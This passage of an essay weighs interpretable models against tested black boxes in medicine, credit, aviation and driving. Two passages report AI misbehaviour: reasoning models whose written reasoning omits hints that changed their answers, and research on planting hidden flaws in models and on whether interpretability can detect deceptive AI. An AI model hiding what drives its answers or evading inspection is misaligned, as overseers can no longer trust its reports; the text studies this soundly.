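The pneumonia case that Renkl retold shows what people can gain by reading a model. Caruana, Lou and colleagues gave the full account in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015). In the mid-1990s, a large project tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. Neural networks did best, with an AUC of 0.86 on one data set, against 0.77 for logistic regression, an additive model limited to straight-line effects. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random patient who died as higher risk than a random survivor, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

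Another system in the project was less accurate but produced rules that people could read. One rule captured the asthma pattern, which was dangerous to use in deciding whom to admit because it reflected the intensive care those patients had received.

The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They knew how to fix that pattern, for instance by retraining without asthmatics, but they could not find out what else the networks had learned. Pregnant women, for example, might also have received aggressive treatment and would therefore appear safe to send home. The team chose logistic regression, which was less accurate but let them correct the weight on asthma by hand.

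Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the data sets, with 14,199 patients and 46 features. They trained an additive model with one term per feature and ten terms for pairs of features. Its AUC of 0.857 was slightly better than those of logistic regression (0.843) and two opaque methods built from many decision trees (0.846 and 0.849). The graph for asthma immediately showed the old pattern, in which asthma lowered the predicted risk. A doctor could set that term to zero, or redraw it so that asthma raised the risk, without changing the other terms.

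The graphs also revealed problems that the 1990s team had missed. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain both appeared to protect patients, probably because patients with these conditions had also received earlier and more intensive care. The rule-based system had produced no rules showing these patterns. According to AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a 2017 conference abstract, the old neural network had probably learned the chest pain pattern too, and a similar one for heart disease. The heart rate graph had an odd shape because someone had entered every normal rate as zero, which left no rates between 40 and 120 in the data.

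This is good evidence that readable terms expose hazards before anyone gets hurt. It does not show that a post hoc method would have missed them, because Caruana and colleagues did not try one on a neural network. The 1990s team inferred the flaw in their networks from a separate readable model, which is similar to what a post hoc method does.

### Readable to whom?

A model designed to be understandable can still be too large to read in full. Caruana and colleagues also predicted which patients would return to hospital within 30 days, using 3,956 features. Their additive model performed about as well as the best opaque one (0.783 against 0.784), but it had more than 4,000 terms. Rather than present them all, they sorted the terms by their effect on each patient's predicted risk. For a patient with a 93 per cent predicted risk, the top terms were counts of hospital stays, including 19 in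 the past year.

Individual graphs can also be hard to interpret. In *BAM*, Koike (2026) argues that the pair terms in leading additive models have such irregular contours that practitioners cannot check them against what they know. Koike limited each pair to a simple bell-shaped surface and matched the accuracy of standard additive models on six data sets. Models with unrestricted pairs were still slightly more accurate, so some of the accuracy that people credit to readable models may come from terms too irregular to interpret.

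Decision trees have a different weakness, in that the path to a decision can include conditions that did not affect it. Suppose a tree first splits applicants by income and then, on both branches, refuses anyone with a past bankruptcy. A low-income applicant with a past bankruptcy will find both reasons on the path, though income made no difference. *No silver bullet*, a paper on explaining interpretable models, describes this problem and recommends computing the shortest correct explanation even for readable models.

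In *It's Just Not That Simple* (2022), Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues tested whether people understand interpretable models better than black boxes. They used two models of each kind to identify pupils at risk of failing and to estimate house prices. Participants had to predict a model's output and name its most important feature. Their scores showed no statistically significant difference between the two kinds of model, and the best scores came from people working with black boxes. Many participants shown a decision tree picked the feature at the top as the most important, whether or not it was.

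The result is evidence against the assumption that a readable form is enough for ordinary users, but it weakens Rudin's main point less. Participants saw one case at a time and did not have to find a hidden flaw, whereas the doctors who noticed the asthma term were experts with time to study the whole model.

### Shapley values and why methods disagree

SHAP is an attribution method that divides a score among features. It uses a rule that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised for sharing the winnings of a game among its players.

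Suppose a bank's network estimates default risk from only debt and missed payments. For people with fewer than two missed payments, the risk is 10 per cent at a debt of 5,000 euros and rises by 1 point with each further 1,000 euros. For people with two or more, it is 30 per cent at 5,000 euros and rises by 3 points with each further 1,000. An applicant who owes 9,000 euros and has missed three payments therefore has a risk of 42 per cent. The bank compares her with an approved customer who owes 5,000 euros and has missed no payments, and whose risk is 10 per cent. SHAP has to split the extra 32 points between debt and missed payments.

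The division depends on which feature changes first:

| Order of change | Credited to debt | Credited to missed payments |
|---|---|---|
| Debt first (10 → 14 → 42) | 4 | 28 |
| Missed payments first (10 → 30 → 42) | 12 | 20 |
| Average (the Shapley value) | 8 | 24 |

With more features, the rule averages over every possible order. Ten features can be ordered in more than 3.6 million ways, so software generally uses shortcuts or estimates.

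LIME could give the bank the opposite answer. If it varies the applicant's details only slightly, say between 8,000 and 10,000 euros of debt and between two and four missed payments, the risk rises with debt but does not change with missed payments, because she never falls below the threshold of two. LIME's simple model would then put all the weight on debt, while SHAP attributes three quarters of the difference to missed payments. Both describe the network correctly, because SHAP compares the applicant with somebody else, while LIME describes how small changes would affect her score.

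The choice of comparison customer matters just as much. If the approved customer had also missed two payments, SHAP would attribute the entire difference, now 12 points, to debt and none to missed payments. A bank could pick whichever method or customer produced the most convenient reason. Readable models don't remove this ambiguity, since there are several ways to decide which factor mattered most in any model whose features interact. But anyone who could read the bank's rule would see the threshold and could check the bank's stated reason against it.

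Attributions can also differ because the models differ. Li simulated 10,000 credit scores from a known formula and trained five models of several kinds, all of which predicted the scores with low error. Under the formula, the share of available credit in use mattered slightly more than late payments, but SHAP reversed that order for two of the models. Each explanation may still be faithful to its model, because models in a Rashomon set can reach similar predictions in different ways. Rudin's position faces the same difficulty, since a person who reads one of many equally accurate interpretable models learns how that model works, but not necessarily how the world works.

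### Measuring faithfulness

If post hoc explanations can be unfaithful, it would help to measure how unfaithful they are. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) shows that common measures of faithfulness can rank the same two explanations in opposite order.

Two of these measures test whether an explanation names the right features. Sufficiency measures how far the score falls when only the named features are kept, and the explanation counts as faithful if the fall is small. Comprehensiveness measures how far the score falls when the named features are removed, so a faithful explanation should produce a large fall. Suppose a network puts an applicant's risk of default at 90 per cent because of missed payments, an earlier default and high debt. One explanation names missed payments and another names debt.

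| Explanation | Risk with only this feature | Risk without this feature |
|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | 70 | 85 |
| Debt | 40 | 75 |

Missed payments are the more faithful explanation by sufficiency, because keeping only them lowers the risk by 20 points, compared with 50 for keeping only debt. Debt is more faithful by comprehensiveness, because removing it lowers the risk by 15 points, compared with 5 for removing missed payments. Missed payments do badly on comprehensiveness only because the earlier default carries much of the same information.

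Shanklin and colleagues compare eight measures of faithfulness and find that they conflict because an explanation can be interpreted in different ways. "Missed payments", given as the explanation for a refusal, might mean that the missed payments were enough for the refusal, or that the refusal depended on them. They conclude that people should first decide which meaning they need, based on the explanation's purpose, and then choose a measure that tests it. A developer who calls an explanation method "faithful" without naming the measure therefore gives a hospital or a bank very little information. Rudin's premise has a similar gap, because how far an explanation departs from its model depends partly on how the explanation is interpreted.

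Language models raise the problem in a new form, because they can write out reasons for their own answers. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one of the answers. When a hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether the model's written reasoning mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 per cent of such cases and DeepSeek's R1 in 39 per cent. Newer models have long replaced both, so the percentages are weak evidence about current systems, but the experiment shows that a model can give a fluent, plausible argument that omits what changed its answer.

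Li cites other researchers' 2025 warning against using language-model output directly as explanation, and then tries to make such output dependable. In Li's system, one language model writes explanations, another makes predictions from them, and a third revises the instructions until the errors stop falling. The system predicted customer departures, patient survival and clicks more accurately than the standard methods Li compared it with. But Li defines a faithful explanation as one that matches the true patterns in the data. The better predictions are evidence that the explanations do this, but not that they report what the model relied on.

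### What readability costs on tables

The premise that interpretable models can match black boxes in accuracy has held up well in many comparisons on tabular data. Bell and colleagues found that the two had similar overall accuracy. The black boxes did better only on a measure tailored to the task, such as how many of the top quarter of pupils by predicted risk really were at risk. That measure matters most to a school that can tutor only a quarter of its pupils. INSEAD's *AI Can Be Both Accurate and Transparent* (2023) describes tests on nearly 100 data sets, in which a more explainable model could be used without losing accuracy about 70 per cent of the time.

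In the remaining cases, an interpretable model can perform much worse than a black box. *XNNTab* (2025) compares models on seven data sets by macro F1, a score from 0 to 1 that gives every class equal weight. A decision tree nearly matched the best black box on one data set (0.735 against 0.751) but scored well below it on another (0.448 against 0.638). *XNNTab* also introduces a neural network designed to be interpretable, which scored 0.634 on the second data set, so a poor result for one interpretable model doesn't show that all of them will do poorly.

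*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 real tabular data sets. Boosted additive models and a method that searches for short formulas usually predicted quantities best. When the task was to sort cases into classes, no ranking of the methods held across data sets, and a data set's properties did not predict which method would do best. A team whose first readable model performs poorly may therefore get better results from another.

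However, additive models struggle when the outcome depends on many features acting together, as *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) notes, though they remain competitive on tabular data, especially small datasets. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.917 for a black box and 0.900 for an additive model, and describes the difference as a real loss in performance. It then builds a new predictor from the black box's explanations and measures how much accuracy is lost. The loss was small, so the paper favours keeping the black box and explaining it. This directly challenges Rudin, although a small average loss is compatible with large errors for a few people, as Li's theorem shows.

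Most claims that readable models are equally accurate also compare them with older methods. For example, *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) calls boosted additive models competitive with random forests and XGBoost, which both combine many decision trees. Such tree-based methods were long the most accurate on tabular data, and they still held three of the top five places in a ranking from *TabArena* (2025), a benchmark for tabular prediction. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) reported that by September 2026 the top ten consisted entirely of tabular foundation models and automated systems that tune and combine many models. A tabular foundation model is a large network already trained on many tables that can make predictions for a new one straight away.

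*TabAbax* (2026) reports TabArena results for 51 data sets, in which the leading foundation model won 95 per cent of its comparisons with other methods and a tuned combination of boosted trees won 56 per cent. On average, using the best method for each data set would have cut the boosted trees' error by about a fifth. Matching boosted trees therefore no longer means matching the best opaque model. Rudin suggested that the Rashomon set include models whose accuracy is within a set tolerance of the best boosted trees. If a more accurate model becomes the benchmark and the tolerance stays the same, fewer models qualify, and the readable ones may be among those excluded.

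The lead is less certain when conditions change. Prior Labs, which sells access to its models, found that tuned conventional networks still scored highest on tables in a second benchmark where the test data came from later dates or new groups, such as an unfamiliar hospital. Its own model matched them on tables of up to 100,000 rows. Those conventional networks are also opaque, so the result doesn't strengthen the case for readable models.

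Rudin's premise still applies to many decisions about loans, parole and patients, where the data are tables and making a model readable often sacrifices little or no accuracy. The sacrifice is usually far smaller than the 20 percentage points in the choice that Hunsicker and colleagues offered their participants. A bank or court can measure the difference in accuracy by building a readable model and an unreadable one and testing both on its own cases.

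### Images and language

Individual pixels have no meaning, so a points table makes no sense for photographs. A common post hoc method highlights the parts of a picture that influenced a network's answer. Rudin shows how little this can explain, using a photograph of a husky. The highlighted areas look almost the same whether the proposed answer is "husky" or "flute".

Rudin's alternative is a prototype network. During training it picks out typical parts of pictures, such as the head of a clay-coloured sparrow. It then classifies a new picture by adding up how closely the picture's parts resemble these prototypes. The similarities that a person sees are the ones that determine the answer, and Rudin reports that such networks were about as accurate as the black boxes they were based on. But they are only partly readable, because a person can see that the network matched one bird's throat to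 another's but not how the underlying deep network computed the similarity. Rudin's result dates from 2018, so it doesn't show that prototype networks match today's best image models.

The reply to Rudin is stronger for language tasks. Leonelli (2026) argues in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* that "one cannot replace an LLM [large language model] with a decision tree." Leonelli gives no measurements, but the claim is hard to dispute. No readable model can summarise a medical history or answer a free-form legal question as a large language model does, so there is no substitute to use under Rudin's rule.

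Leonelli's own proposal keeps part of this view by moving the decision out of the language model. In a benefits office, the language model would read a claimant's documents and extract facts such as income and residence. A Bayesian network, a diagram of variables and probabilities that experts draw up in advance, would then assess eligibility. The claimant could challenge a particular link in the diagram. If the language model misread a payslip, however, the network's calculation would be correct but based on the wrong income. Leonelli considers translating text into variables an unsolved problem.

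Grote and Buchholz, in *Shaking up the dogma*, argue that the conflict between accuracy and interpretability often disappears once people specify what a model is for, because either some model offers both or one option is clearly better for the purpose. The choice is hardest when the opaque model would save lives. *Stop comparing spells*, a defence of readable models in medicine, imagines two systems that warn of cardiac arrest in intensive care. One uses five familiar measurements and catches 75 per cent of cases. The other combines hundreds of variables in ways that are hard to interpret and catches 85 per cent, or 100 more in every 1,000 arrests. The paper argues that such gaps often reflect too little investment in readable models. That may be a good reason to fund better ones, but it does not help a patient whose hospital has to choose between these two systems now. The philosopher Alex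 John London defends opaque medical tools for such choices.

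## The view that proven reliability matters more than explanation

A hospital choosing between the two cardiac arrest alarms can count how many arrests each one catches without knowing how either works. On the third view, the hospital should choose by that count. London defended this view for medicine in 2019, pointing out that doctors have always used treatments they could not explain. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and they have prescribed lithium as a mood stabiliser for half a century although nobody is sure why it works.

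London adds that treatments based on convincing explanations have sometimes harmed patients. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to milder operations because, in theory, removing as much breast tissue as possible would stop the cancer returning. Clinical trials showed the theory was false. In another trial, researchers gave beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to people at high risk of lung cancer. They stopped the trial early because those people were getting more cancer, and dying more often, than the comparison group. London concludes that where doctors know little about causes, a good test result deserves more confidence than a good theory. He calls a blanket preference for simpler models "simply a lethal prejudice" because a less accurate system leaves some patients undiagnosed.

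London also reads the pneumonia case differently from Caruana and colleagues. In London's view, the model's prediction for asthmatics was correct, and would be wrong only if used to predict who would die without the usual care. The data could not support that prediction for anyone, since every patient in them had received some treatment. London recommends working out which question the data can be used to answer, testing the model on that question and forbidding other uses.

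This is a fair account of the error, but somebody still had to notice it. Testing the model on more patients from the same hospitals would only have confirmed its accuracy. London asks for more than that, including trials that compare a system with standard care and measure patient outcomes. Such a trial would probably have exposed the problem, but only after some asthmatics had gone home and become dangerously ill, whereas reading the rule exposed it without harming any patients.

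The comparison with drugs has another weakness. A drug that works in one hospital will usually work in the next because human biology is much the same in both, but a model's accuracy can depend on the local scanners, patients and how staff fill in forms. London therefore wants developers to test models on data from several settings, find the conditions under which they fail, and keep auditing them once they are in use.

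London's argument also doesn't apply to every high-stakes system. London contrasts medicine with structural engineering, where people know the causes well enough to calculate whether a bridge will stand and to explain the calculation. Engineers understand the physics of a power grid in much the same way. The argument that explanation is a luxury where causal knowledge is poor therefore applies to much of healthcare, but it gives grid operators no reason to do without explanation.

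### Reliability as a reason for belief

London's argument relies on the philosophical claim that people can be justified in believing a result without knowing how it came about. Durán and Jongsma defend this claim under the name computational reliabilism in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (2021). They imagine a program, dose-AI, that calculates chemotherapy doses. In their view, medical staff are justified in trusting a dose if the program is reliable, meaning it gives trustworthy results most of the time.

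The staff then need evidence that the program is reliable, and Durán and Jongsma adopt four indicators from earlier work on computer simulation. First, developers can verify the program by comparing its answers with known solutions, and validate it by comparing them with experimental data. Second, they can analyse its robustness to learn whether a result reflects the disease or a simplification in the model. Third, they can review the successes and failures of similar programs. Fourth, experts can judge whether the program and its results make sense. None of these checks requires anyone to follow the calculation. Durán calls the theory externalist because the justification comes from outside the algorithm.

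The last indicator requires some understanding of the system. Suppose a system predicts from photographs of faces who is a criminal, and does well on its test data. Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need!*, notes that it would still fail the reliabilist's standard, because experts know that the shape of a face is not a reliable sign of criminality. But the experts can object only because they know what the system takes as its input. If a network received thousands of facts about each person and depended on something equally absurd without anyone realizing it, the experts would not know to object.

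Durán and Jongsma also argue against post hoc explanation. If a second algorithm produces a heat map or a decision tree to explain dose-AI, the doctor needs a reason to believe that algorithm too, and it may be just as opaque as the first. This argument works well against methods such as LIME, but it does not apply to Rudin's proposal, since a model that people can read directly needs no second algorithm. Durán and Jongsma later add transparency to the list of indicators and call it necessary, though not sufficient, for establishing reliability. That is hard to reconcile with their claim that reliabilism does not require it.

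Krishnan, another philosopher, reached a similar position in 2020 by asking what people want explanations for and whether something else could serve the same purpose. According to Buijsman, one purpose Krishnan considers is justification, such as giving a doctor grounds for accepting a diagnosis. Krishnan replies that a reliable enough process already provides those grounds. People rely on their eyesight in this way without knowing how the brain recognises a face. Krishnan likewise holds that people can detect discrimination from a system's outcomes.

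Durán and Jongsma stress that having reason to believe a result is not enough to justify acting on it. Suppose a reliable algorithm detects a raised risk that a premature baby will develop sepsis, a life-threatening infection. One doctor gives antibiotics immediately to be safe. Another waits for the first symptoms, also to be safe, because antibiotics have side effects and the baby may never become ill. The prediction supports both decisions. The parents need to hear about the infection, the drugs and their risks, which a doctor can explain without being able to explain the algorithm.

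Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, reach the same practical conclusion from the failures of existing methods. A heat map may show that a network's diagnosis of pneumonia depended on the right part of a chest x-ray, but not which feature there it depended on, so the doctor has to guess whether it was the shadow of an infection or something irrelevant in the same place. People tend to assume that it was the feature they would have used themselves. Ghassemi and colleagues think that such methods can help developers find faults in a model but cannot reassure a doctor about an individual patient. For that reassurance, they recommend thorough validation, including on patients from other hospitals.

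On the other side, *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that even an approximate explanation can improve the combined accuracy of doctors and AI. This is a claim about how people perform that experiments can test.

### Aircraft collision avoidance

Aircraft collision avoidance, which Doshi-Velez and Kim exempted from explanation, is probably the best example of this view. For decades, airliners have carried a system called TCAS, which tracks nearby aircraft through their radio transponders and tells the pilots to climb or descend if there is a risk of collision. Engineers wrote its rules by hand, but they had a computer work out the rules for its successor, ACAS X.

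The engineers first describe an encounter by a few numbers, such as the difference in altitude, how fast each aircraft is climbing or descending, and the time left until they pass. They estimate how these numbers are likely to change from one second to the next under each possible piece of advice. Then they assign costs: a very high one to a near-collision, and low ones to alerting the pilots or reversing earlier advice. The best advice a in a situation s is the one that achieves the minimum in

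J(s) = minₐ [C(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) J(s′)]

Here C is the immediate cost, P is the probability that situation s′ comes next, and J is the lowest expected total cost from a situation onwards. The computer starts at the moment the aircraft pass, where the cost is known, and works backwards one step at a time. The results go into a large table, so in flight the system only has to look up its current situation.

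Suppose the system assigns a penalty of 10,000 to a near-collision and 10 to an alert. In one situation, the chance of a near-collision is 0.2 per cent if the system stays silent and 0.01 per cent if it tells the pilots to climb. Staying silent has an expected penalty of 20, and telling them to climb has an expected penalty of 11, including 10 for the alert, so the system tells them to climb. If the chance of a near-collision under silence were only 0.05 per cent, the expected penalty for silence would be 5 and the system would stay silent.

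To validate the table, engineers used radar recordings to build statistical models of aircraft encounters. They simulated millions of encounters, including ones in which pilots responded late or not at all, and compared the table's results with those of TCAS. Test flights followed. Other researchers used mathematical proof to determine when each piece of advice was safe. They found cases in which an early version of the table gave unsafe advice even though safe advice existed.

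Pilots follow such a system without hearing a reason because they have no time to weigh one. The instruction typically comes less than 40 seconds before the aircraft pass, and pilots have about five seconds to begin responding. They may not be able to see the other aircraft. The systems on the two aircraft also coordinate so that one crew climbs while the other descends, which works only if both crews obey. In July 2002, over Überlingen in southern Germany, an air traffic controller told a Russian crew to descend while their TCAS told them to climb. They descended, as did the crew of a cargo aircraft who were following their own TCAS, and the collision killed all 71 people on the two aircraft. International rules now make clear that the system's instruction takes priority over the controller's.

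So the people who act on a high-stakes system may be better off without an explanation at the moment of decision. Its engineers may still need to understand it. The engineers of ACAS X chose the costs themselves, and they knew the physics of flight and the method of calculation. Nobody can read the whole table, but everyone involved knows what problem it solves. There is no such description of what a network has learned from examples, so confidence in it has to rest much more heavily on tests.

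### How much testing is enough

Suppose a system fails with probability p each time it is used, and the uses are independent. The chance of n uses without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this chance to 5 per cent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

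p ≈ 3/n

Under what statisticians call the rule of three, a tester who sees no failures in n uses can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. If the true rate were higher, n uses without a failure would occur less than one time in twenty. A tester can also use the rule to work out how many failure-free uses are needed to show that the failure rate is below a given limit.

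| What the tester wants to show | Highest acceptable failure rate | Clean record needed |
|---|---|---|
| An alarm misses fewer than 1 in 100 cardiac arrests | 1 in 100 | 300 arrests |
| A car is no deadlier than American road traffic in 2013 | 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles | 275 million miles |
| An aircraft system meets the usual limit for catastrophic failures | 1 per billion flight hours | 3 billion flight hours |

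Hospitals can manage the first of these. They can also compare the two cardiac arrest alarms, because those alarms fail often. If each alarm is tested on 300 arrests, the difference between their success rates will vary by chance with a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points, so a true gap of 10 points will nearly always show. The third view is therefore practical for systems that fail this often.

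The figure for cars is much harder to reach. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need twelve and a half years to cover 275 million miles. The requirement rises to about 435 million miles after one death and 578 million after two. Meeting it would show only that the cars are no worse than ordinary traffic. Showing that they cause a fifth fewer deaths would take about 5 billion miles. Over that distance, ordinary traffic would cause about 55 deaths and the safer cars about 44, a difference barely large enough to rule out luck.

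Driverless taxis have started to supply such mileage. Waymo, the largest American operator, had driven 127 million miles with nobody at the wheel by the end of September 2025. At the 2013 death rate, ordinary traffic would have produced about 1.4 deaths over that distance, and an equally dangerous fleet would have had a 25 per cent chance of producing none. In January 2025, a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and somebody died. The Waymo was not at fault, but the rate for ordinary traffic counts deaths regardless of fault, so a fair comparison has to include this one. The 127 million miles therefore provide very little evidence of whether Waymo's death rate differs from that of ordinary traffic.

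Injuries are far more common than deaths and therefore more informative. Over its first 96 million driverless miles, up to June 2025, Waymo reported 91 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same cities. The company made the comparison itself, but it publishes its data and methods, and the difference is much too large to be chance. This is good evidence that the cars are safer than human drivers on the streets where they operate. Deaths probably fall along with serious injuries, but a rare fault could kill people without causing many lesser crashes first. Most of those miles were on city streets, so they are weaker evidence of safety on motorways. Waymo also keeps updating the software, so the miles were driven by a series of versions rather than by the one now on the road.

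Testing alone cannot show that a system meets the aircraft standard. A fleet of 10,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would need a century to fly 3 billion hours. Aviation engineers have never relied on such tests. They keep critical components simple enough to analyse, and argue from the design that a catastrophic failure is extremely unlikely. The results have been very good. According to the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report by a committee of American experts, someone who took a flight every day under 2022 conditions could expect to fly for about 25,000 years before a fatal accident.

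The committee compares the usual limit of one error in a billion with the best image classifier it cites, which correctly labels 97 per cent of pictures in a standard test. The comparison is loose, because the classifier's errors are measured per picture and safety limits are usually set per hour, and a car's cameras take many pictures of the same cyclist. But the committee is surely right that better training alone will not close a gap this large.

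Engineers can instead build a safe system from unsafe parts. The National Academies suggest adding radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) in case a camera fails, or having the model output its uncertainty so that the car can slow down. If each sensor independently missed 3 per cent of obstacles, three sensors would all miss the same obstacle about 27 times in a million (0.03³), and six would do so less than once in a billion. But sensors tend to fail together, for instance in heavy snow. If all six fail together in even one situation in 100,000, the failure rate is 10,000 times the one-in-a-billion target, however good the sensors are otherwise.

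Simulation can multiply the number of tests, as it did for ACAS X. The National Academies say that test tracks alone can never cover enough conditions and that developers also need detailed virtual copies of the vehicle and its surroundings. The simulated miles are only as good as those copies. If a simulator leaves out some kind of radar reflection, it will never reveal that the car brakes for it. The committee also wants manufacturers to show that a system is safe before it goes into wide use, and independent investigators to study what goes wrong afterwards.

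However much a system is tested, the results show only how it performs under the test conditions. The National Academies describe a drone, trained by trial and error, that beat a Swiss champion by half a second around a racecourse. Human champions won easily after the organisers changed the course slightly, a weakness that thousands of perfect laps of the first course would not have revealed.

### Evidence from inside the model

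If tests cannot reach the target, engineers need other evidence, and the model itself is an obvious place to look. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that a network contains a hidden fault that makes it fail in one case in a million. After 100,000 clean tests, the chance of a fault falls only to about 0.9 per cent, because a faulty network would pass that many tests nine times out of ten. Now suppose that engineers can inspect the network's internal workings with a method that finds such faults 80 per cent of the time and never raises a false alarm. If they find nothing, the chance of a fault falls from 1 per cent to 0.2 per cent. Testing alone would require about 1.6 million clean tests to lower it that far.

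A reliabilist can accept this argument for explanation, since it treats inspecting the model's internals as one more indicator of reliability. The argument also supports the first view's claim that explanation serves reliability where errors are severe. But the explanation is for engineers and inspectors, and the people who use the system may never see it.

Proving reliability is already partly possible for small networks. Some programs can prove that a network will behave in a certain way for every input within a given range, which testing cannot do. In 2023 engineers applied one to an experimental neural network for avoiding aircraft collisions. They confirmed that the aircraft always turned away from another one flying dangerously close in the same direction, but found that it did not always turn away from an oncoming aircraft at the minimum distance, which nobody had intended. Such a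 proof does not explain why the network behaves as it does, and the method is still difficult to apply to large networks.

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what the internal parts of a neural network do. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, made the case for this research in his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*. He argued that companies keep AI out of many financial and safety-critical uses because they cannot set limits on its behaviour, and a few mistakes could do great harm. If they could see inside a model, they could put better bounds on the errors it might make. Amodei hoped for something like a brain scan that would reveal most of a model's problems, including a tendency to deceive people, and wanted Anthropic to have one by 2027. As evidence, the essay described an experiment in which one team deliberately gave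 a model a hidden flaw and several other teams tried to find it. Most of them succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools.

The experiment shows that such tools can help people who know there is something to find. An inspector examining a new model does not know that, and has to decide what it means to find nothing. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, raised this problem in May 2025 in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*. Nanda argued that current methods reconstruct a network's workings only approximately, and that the part they leave out could contain a dangerous pattern. A clean inspection therefore does not prove that a model is safe. Nanda expected no other method to give high reliability either, and still favoured interpretability as one safeguard among several.

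In the example's terms, Nanda doubts that anyone knows whether the method finds 80 per cent of such faults. If it finds only a tenth, a clean inspection lowers the chance of a fault from 1 per cent to 0.9 per cent, no better than the 100,000 tests. Researchers can estimate the detection rate by planting faults and counting how many their methods find, though planted faults may be easier to find than those that arise in training. The National Academies committee was similarly cautious about the deep networks then in use, because engineers could not inspect them for gaps in what they had learned. It listed better explanation methods as a research need. Evidence from inside a model can in principle provide assurance that testing cannot, but how much it adds today depends on a detection rate that nobody has measured well.

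### Accurate models and accurate decisions

Most high-stakes models advise a person who makes the final decision, and critics say this changes what tests of a model's reliability can prove. In *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2023) argue that a more accurate diagnosis does not necessarily make patients healthier, since that depends on how doctors interpret the system's output and how patients receive it. A less accurate system that doctors understand might therefore do more good than a more accurate one that they don't. Hatherley and colleagues write that, in that case, the preference for accurate black boxes may be the lethal prejudice.

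Suppose a doctor and a model each decide whether 1,000 patients have a disease. If the doctor alone is right about 800 and the model about 900, the doctor would misdiagnose 100 more patients than the model.

| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Doctor right** | 730 | 70 |
| **Doctor wrong** | 170 | 30 |

Suppose a doctor and a model that is 90 per cent accurate diagnose the same 1,000 patients and disagree about 240 of them. The model's accuracy is fixed, but the number of patients who get the right diagnosis depends on when the doctor defers to it. If the doctor always defers, 900 do, and if the doctor never defers, 800 do. A doctor who could always tell which diagnosis was right would reach 970. One who deferred whenever the model was wrong, and never when it alone was right, would reach 730, which is worse than working alone.

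London, Krishnan, and Durán and Jongsma judge a system by its results. Buijsman argues against them by the same standard, since the results that matter are the final decisions. In several experiments, people ignored good advice or followed bad advice, so a more accurate system did not always lead to better decisions. Buijsman thinks explanations would help people tell good advice from bad, but admits that the evidence is limited and that the usual explanation methods have made little difference.

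Hatherley and colleagues' second argument is about adoption. If doctors refuse to use systems they cannot understand, patients get no benefit from them, so developers have a reason to build systems that doctors will accept, even if the refusal is mere prejudice. This may well be good commercial advice, but as a defence of explanation it would equally justify fluent, unfaithful explanations, provided that doctors believed them. Hatherley and colleagues also point out that accuracy is not always what doctors want most. Some pathologists in one study used AI only to point out suspicious areas of an image, and did not mind if it was often wrong, since they would examine those areas themselves.

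Buijsman also argues that explanations help after a mistake. A Tesla once mistook the full moon for an orange traffic light and slowed down on the motorway. The cause of that error is easy to guess, but most errors are harder to diagnose. If nobody knows why a system went wrong, its developers can only retrain it and hope that the error disappears, and a person who thinks that a decision rests on bad reasoning cannot challenge that reasoning. Explanations could therefore improve a system over time even if they did not make it more accurate at first. Buijsman concedes that this is partly a hope, since developers who know the cause of an error still have few ways to correct it precisely.

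These replies show that a model's test score is not enough. They are much weaker against London, who asked for trials that measure what happens to patients. A hospital can give nurses on some wards the opaque alarm and nurses on others the readable one, then compare how many patients survive. The result then includes the effects of the nurses' mistakes. Buijsman accepts that if an opaque system still leads to better decisions, nobody who judges by outcomes can object to it. But such a trial covers only the months in which it runs, and a hospital may use the alarm for ten years, while its patients, equipment and nurses' habits all change.

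## The view that explanation is owed to the people a decision affects

On this view, a bank that refuses someone a loan owes that person an explanation, even if years of testing have shown that its model is almost always right. The applicant needs the explanation to correct a mistake, challenge an unfair rule or do better next time. The more a decision can change someone's life, the more they need an explanation, so the case for explanation is strongest in credit, jobs, welfare benefits and criminal justice, whether or not anyone is in physical danger.

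*The Right to Explanation* (Vredenburgh, 2022) gives an influential defence of this view. For example, Washington, D.C., set out in 2009 to improve its schools and brought in a model that scored teachers, partly to decide whom to dismiss. The model was complex, and the company that built it kept the details secret. Teachers who lost their jobs could find nobody to explain why. Sarah Bax, a maths teacher, asked how the city could justify evaluating people by a measure it could not explain. Proof that the scores were accurate on average would not have answered her, because a dismissed teacher wants to know whether their own score was right.

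### Acting for oneself

Vredenburgh treats a right as a limit on what decision-makers may do. To justify a right, one must show that it protects an important and widespread interest from a real threat, that nothing else protects that interest equally well, and that nobody could reasonably reject the burden it imposes.

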